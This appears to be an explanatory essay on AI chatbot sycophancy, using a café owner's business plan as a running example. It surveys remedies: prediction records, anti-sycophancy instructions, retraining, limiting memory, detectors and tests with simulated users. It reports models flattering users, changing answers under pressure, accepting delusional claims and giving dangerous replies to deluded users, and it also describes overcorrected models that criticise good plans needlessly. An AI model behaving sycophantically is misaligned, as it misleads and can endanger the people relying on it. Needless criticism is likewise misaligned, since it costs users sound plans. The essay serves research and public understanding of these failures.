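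Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor check on its answer. Choi and colleagues found that models more often accepted the user's premises and moral position after this kind of follow-up. They also cite earlier research in which such follow-ups made models change their answers 46% of the time and reduced their overall performance by 17%. If a chatbot changes its answer without new evidence, the user learns only that its answers can change under pressure.

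### Looking for evidence against a plan

In the political experiments, a chatbot told to question people's views made those views slightly less extreme. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, people found the rule most often when the chatbot's examples did not depend on their guess.

In both cases the researchers set up the chatbot, and people who ask for criticism themselves may react differently. If a chatbot can produce five objections to any plan, the fact that it produced five for a particular plan isn't useful information. The café owner needs objections she can check, such as that few people walk down the street after three o'clock. She could get evidence that doesn't depend on her guess by asking what happened to every café that opened nearby in the past five years, including the ones that closed.

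She could also go back to her partner, who may know things she hasn't told the chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested whether advising heavy AI users to consult people who disagree improves their judgement.

### Keeping a record of predictions

A record of predictions would give the café owner some of the feedback that helped people in experiments learn to discount a bad adviser. Before opening the chatbot, she writes down a prediction and how likely she thinks it is. After the chat, she estimates the probability again, and she later records what happened. Small questions that are soon settled work best, such as whether Saturday's takings will pass a certain figure or whether the builder will finish by Friday.

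Suppose someone makes 20 predictions and is 80% sure of each. If they are well calibrated, about 16 should come true, and there is only about a 3% chance that 12 or fewer will. If they are really right only 60% of the time, the chance of 12 or fewer is about 58%. Twenty predictions can therefore reveal severe overconfidence, but often won't, and detecting milder overconfidence takes many more.

Comparing the probabilities she wrote before and after each chat with the outcomes would show whether the chats help. If the later ones have worse Brier scores, she should give the chatbot's advice less weight. But good scores on questions about builders and takings wouldn't show that the chatbot is right about her partner. Researchers haven't tested whether people would keep recording their probabilities for long, or whether doing so would protect them from a sycophantic AI.

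### Instructions and retraining

Developers can tell a model not to be sycophantic. For example, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) quotes an instruction to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree".

Dubois and colleagues found that a direct instruction reduced sycophancy, but that having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced it more. They estimated that the direct instruction divided the odds of a reply exceeding any given level of sycophancy by about 1.9, and that rewording the statement as a question divided them by 2.6. When a separate model did the rewording and passed on only the question, the odds fell by a factor of 5.4, perhaps because the answering model never received the user's opinion.

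Some researchers retrain the model on artificial examples that reward independence from the user's opinion. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes an attempt to find and correct the small part of a network responsible for sycophancy. The tests of that method had no human participants. They measured how often the model mirrors users, favours their ideas over other people's or accepts delusional claims.

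A model could do well on many such tests by never changing its mind. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this problem and argues that remedies should preserve a model's ability to revise its views in light of new evidence. For example, if the café owner replies that she has counted customers at a similar shop, the chatbot should reconsider.

Huang and colleagues checked for this problem when they trained two small models not to count repeated reports as new evidence. The models' errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% to 44%, so the training had not simply made them less responsive to all evidence. In a simulated feedback loop, where a more confident model led a simulated person to repeat its claims more often, three measures of error fell by between 65% and 91%. But the prompts stated which reports were copies. The café owner's chatbot would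 have to detect, without being told, that the "projected demand" in her business plan was her own guess.

### Removing praise or limiting memory

Removing praise is easier than correcting a model's opinions, but probably less useful. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly style affected how people saw the AI but not how they judged their own conflicts. Sun and Wang's results suggest that removing the praise but leaving the agreement would make the chatbot seem more trustworthy.

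The longest test of this kind of remedy is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which the neutral AI left validating language out of its replies. Its users were more satisfied with their social lives than users of the sycophantic AI, but not significantly less certain of their own views. The remedy may therefore protect relationships more than it corrects overconfidence, at least over three weeks.

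Developers could also limit what a chatbot remembers. Researchers at Penn State and MIT suggest giving users more control over how models use personal context. Tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues support the idea, since a user profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models. A chatbot could perhaps remember that the café owner has a shop and a partner, but not that she is keen to expand. No one has tested that kind of selective memory on people.

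### Detecting sycophancy as it happens

The Penn State and MIT researchers also propose that chatbots flag replies in which they agree too much. Jiang and colleagues tried to detect from a single reply whether a model had reversed its usual verdict to please the user. Their best detector was right about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse on models that were not included in its training data.

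That accuracy is too low for warning users. Suppose a model gives in 5% of the time, like the most resistant models in the study, and the detector is right 65% of the time about both sycophantic and other replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it would correctly flag about 33 of the 50 sycophantic ones and wrongly flag about 333 of the others. Fewer than one warning in ten would be right, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

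A company could do better than Jiang and colleagues' detector, because it can see the whole conversation. The detector had only the reply, and the models had instructions not to mention the user's preference. A company could also ask its model the same question without the user's opinion and compare the two answers, though this would require an extra reply each time.

A monitor can check the user's messages for signs of delusion. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers provided models with a score showing how delusional the user's latest post seemed. In one example, the model without the score asked a simulated user whether he had noticed other signs that someone was watching him. With it, the model acknowledged his worry and offered to explain how online moderation works.

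Newer models can also be safer without a separate monitor. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested models in a 116-turn conversation with a simulated user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini gave the most dangerous responses, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer. The comparison doesn't show which changes in training made the difference.

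Long tests like this matter because a safeguard that catches one alarming message could miss a belief that grows over weeks, when no single message looks alarming. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that critics say developers often train and test safeguards on single messages.

### Why tests on people matter

Simulated users make long tests cheap and spare real people from harm, but they don't always behave like people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that real users pushed back more when an assistant challenged them. The main simulated user, based on a GPT model, instead pushed back when it judged the assistant to be wrong. A chatbot that doesn't give in to such a user might still give in to a real person who is wrong and annoyed. Some other simulated users, including those based on Claude, behaved more like real users.

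| Remedy | Tested on | Effect on people's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people about AI errors | People using a biased AI | Measured, including after the AI was gone |
| Asking neutral questions or hiding one's opinion | Model output | Not measured |
| Hearing the opposing case | People using chatbots set up to challenge them | Measured only right after the chat |
| Checking predictions against outcomes | People who got feedback from researchers | Measured only within the experiment |
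| Instructions against sycophancy | Model output | Not measured |
| Retraining | Model output and a simulated feedback loop | Not measured |
| Removing validating language | People, for up to three weeks | Certainty measured, but not accuracy |
| Limiting memory | Model output | Not measured |
| Detecting sycophancy or delusion | Model output and simulated users | Not measured |

Better replies probably help people in some cases. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which sycophantic assistance could make it harder for people to correct misconceptions in a technical task. But a less agreeable reply helps only if the person reads it, believes it and remembers it.

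### The costs of a less agreeable chatbot

A developer could reduce sycophancy by making a chatbot more critical of everything, but this would make its criticism less useful. Suppose again that the café owner starts out 50% sure that her plan is good.

| Chatbot | Good plans it endorses | Bad plans it endorses | Her estimate after an endorsement | Her estimate after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
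| Original | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Harsher about everything | 45% | 15% | 75% | 39% |
| Harsher about bad plans only | 90% | 15% | 86% | 11% |

The chatbot that is harsher about everything endorses half as many bad plans. But it also criticises 55% of good plans, up from 10%, so a plan it endorses is no more likely to be good than before. A user who doesn't know the company has changed the chatbot may still take its criticism as seriously as before and give up a plan that would have worked.

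Most tests of sycophancy can't detect this kind of overcorrection. They measure how far a model gives way to the user and treat zero as the best score, as *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* points out, so a model that has become biased against its users can still score well. A better test would include good plans and correct opinions, and count unwarranted criticism as an error too.

Balanced advice can also irritate people. In Sun and Wang's experiment, participants averaged 2.75 on a measure of anger and fault-finding when the chatbot kept presenting both sides, compared with 2.09 when it took their side. People already give too little weight to advice that differs from their own view, and irritation could make them ignore it altogether. They might also switch to a more flattering chatbot, or stop using AI for problems where it would have helped. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, even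 a measurably sycophantic chatbot improved people's answers to questions with a right answer.

Developers may be able to reduce this drawback by keeping the parts of a chatbot's manner that people like. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that people responded well to excitement but not to obsequiousness. It also found that sycophancy overlaps with empathy, so removing sycophancy may also weaken empathy. For an isolated person with few other sources of support, a colder chatbot could be a real loss, even if it gives better advice.
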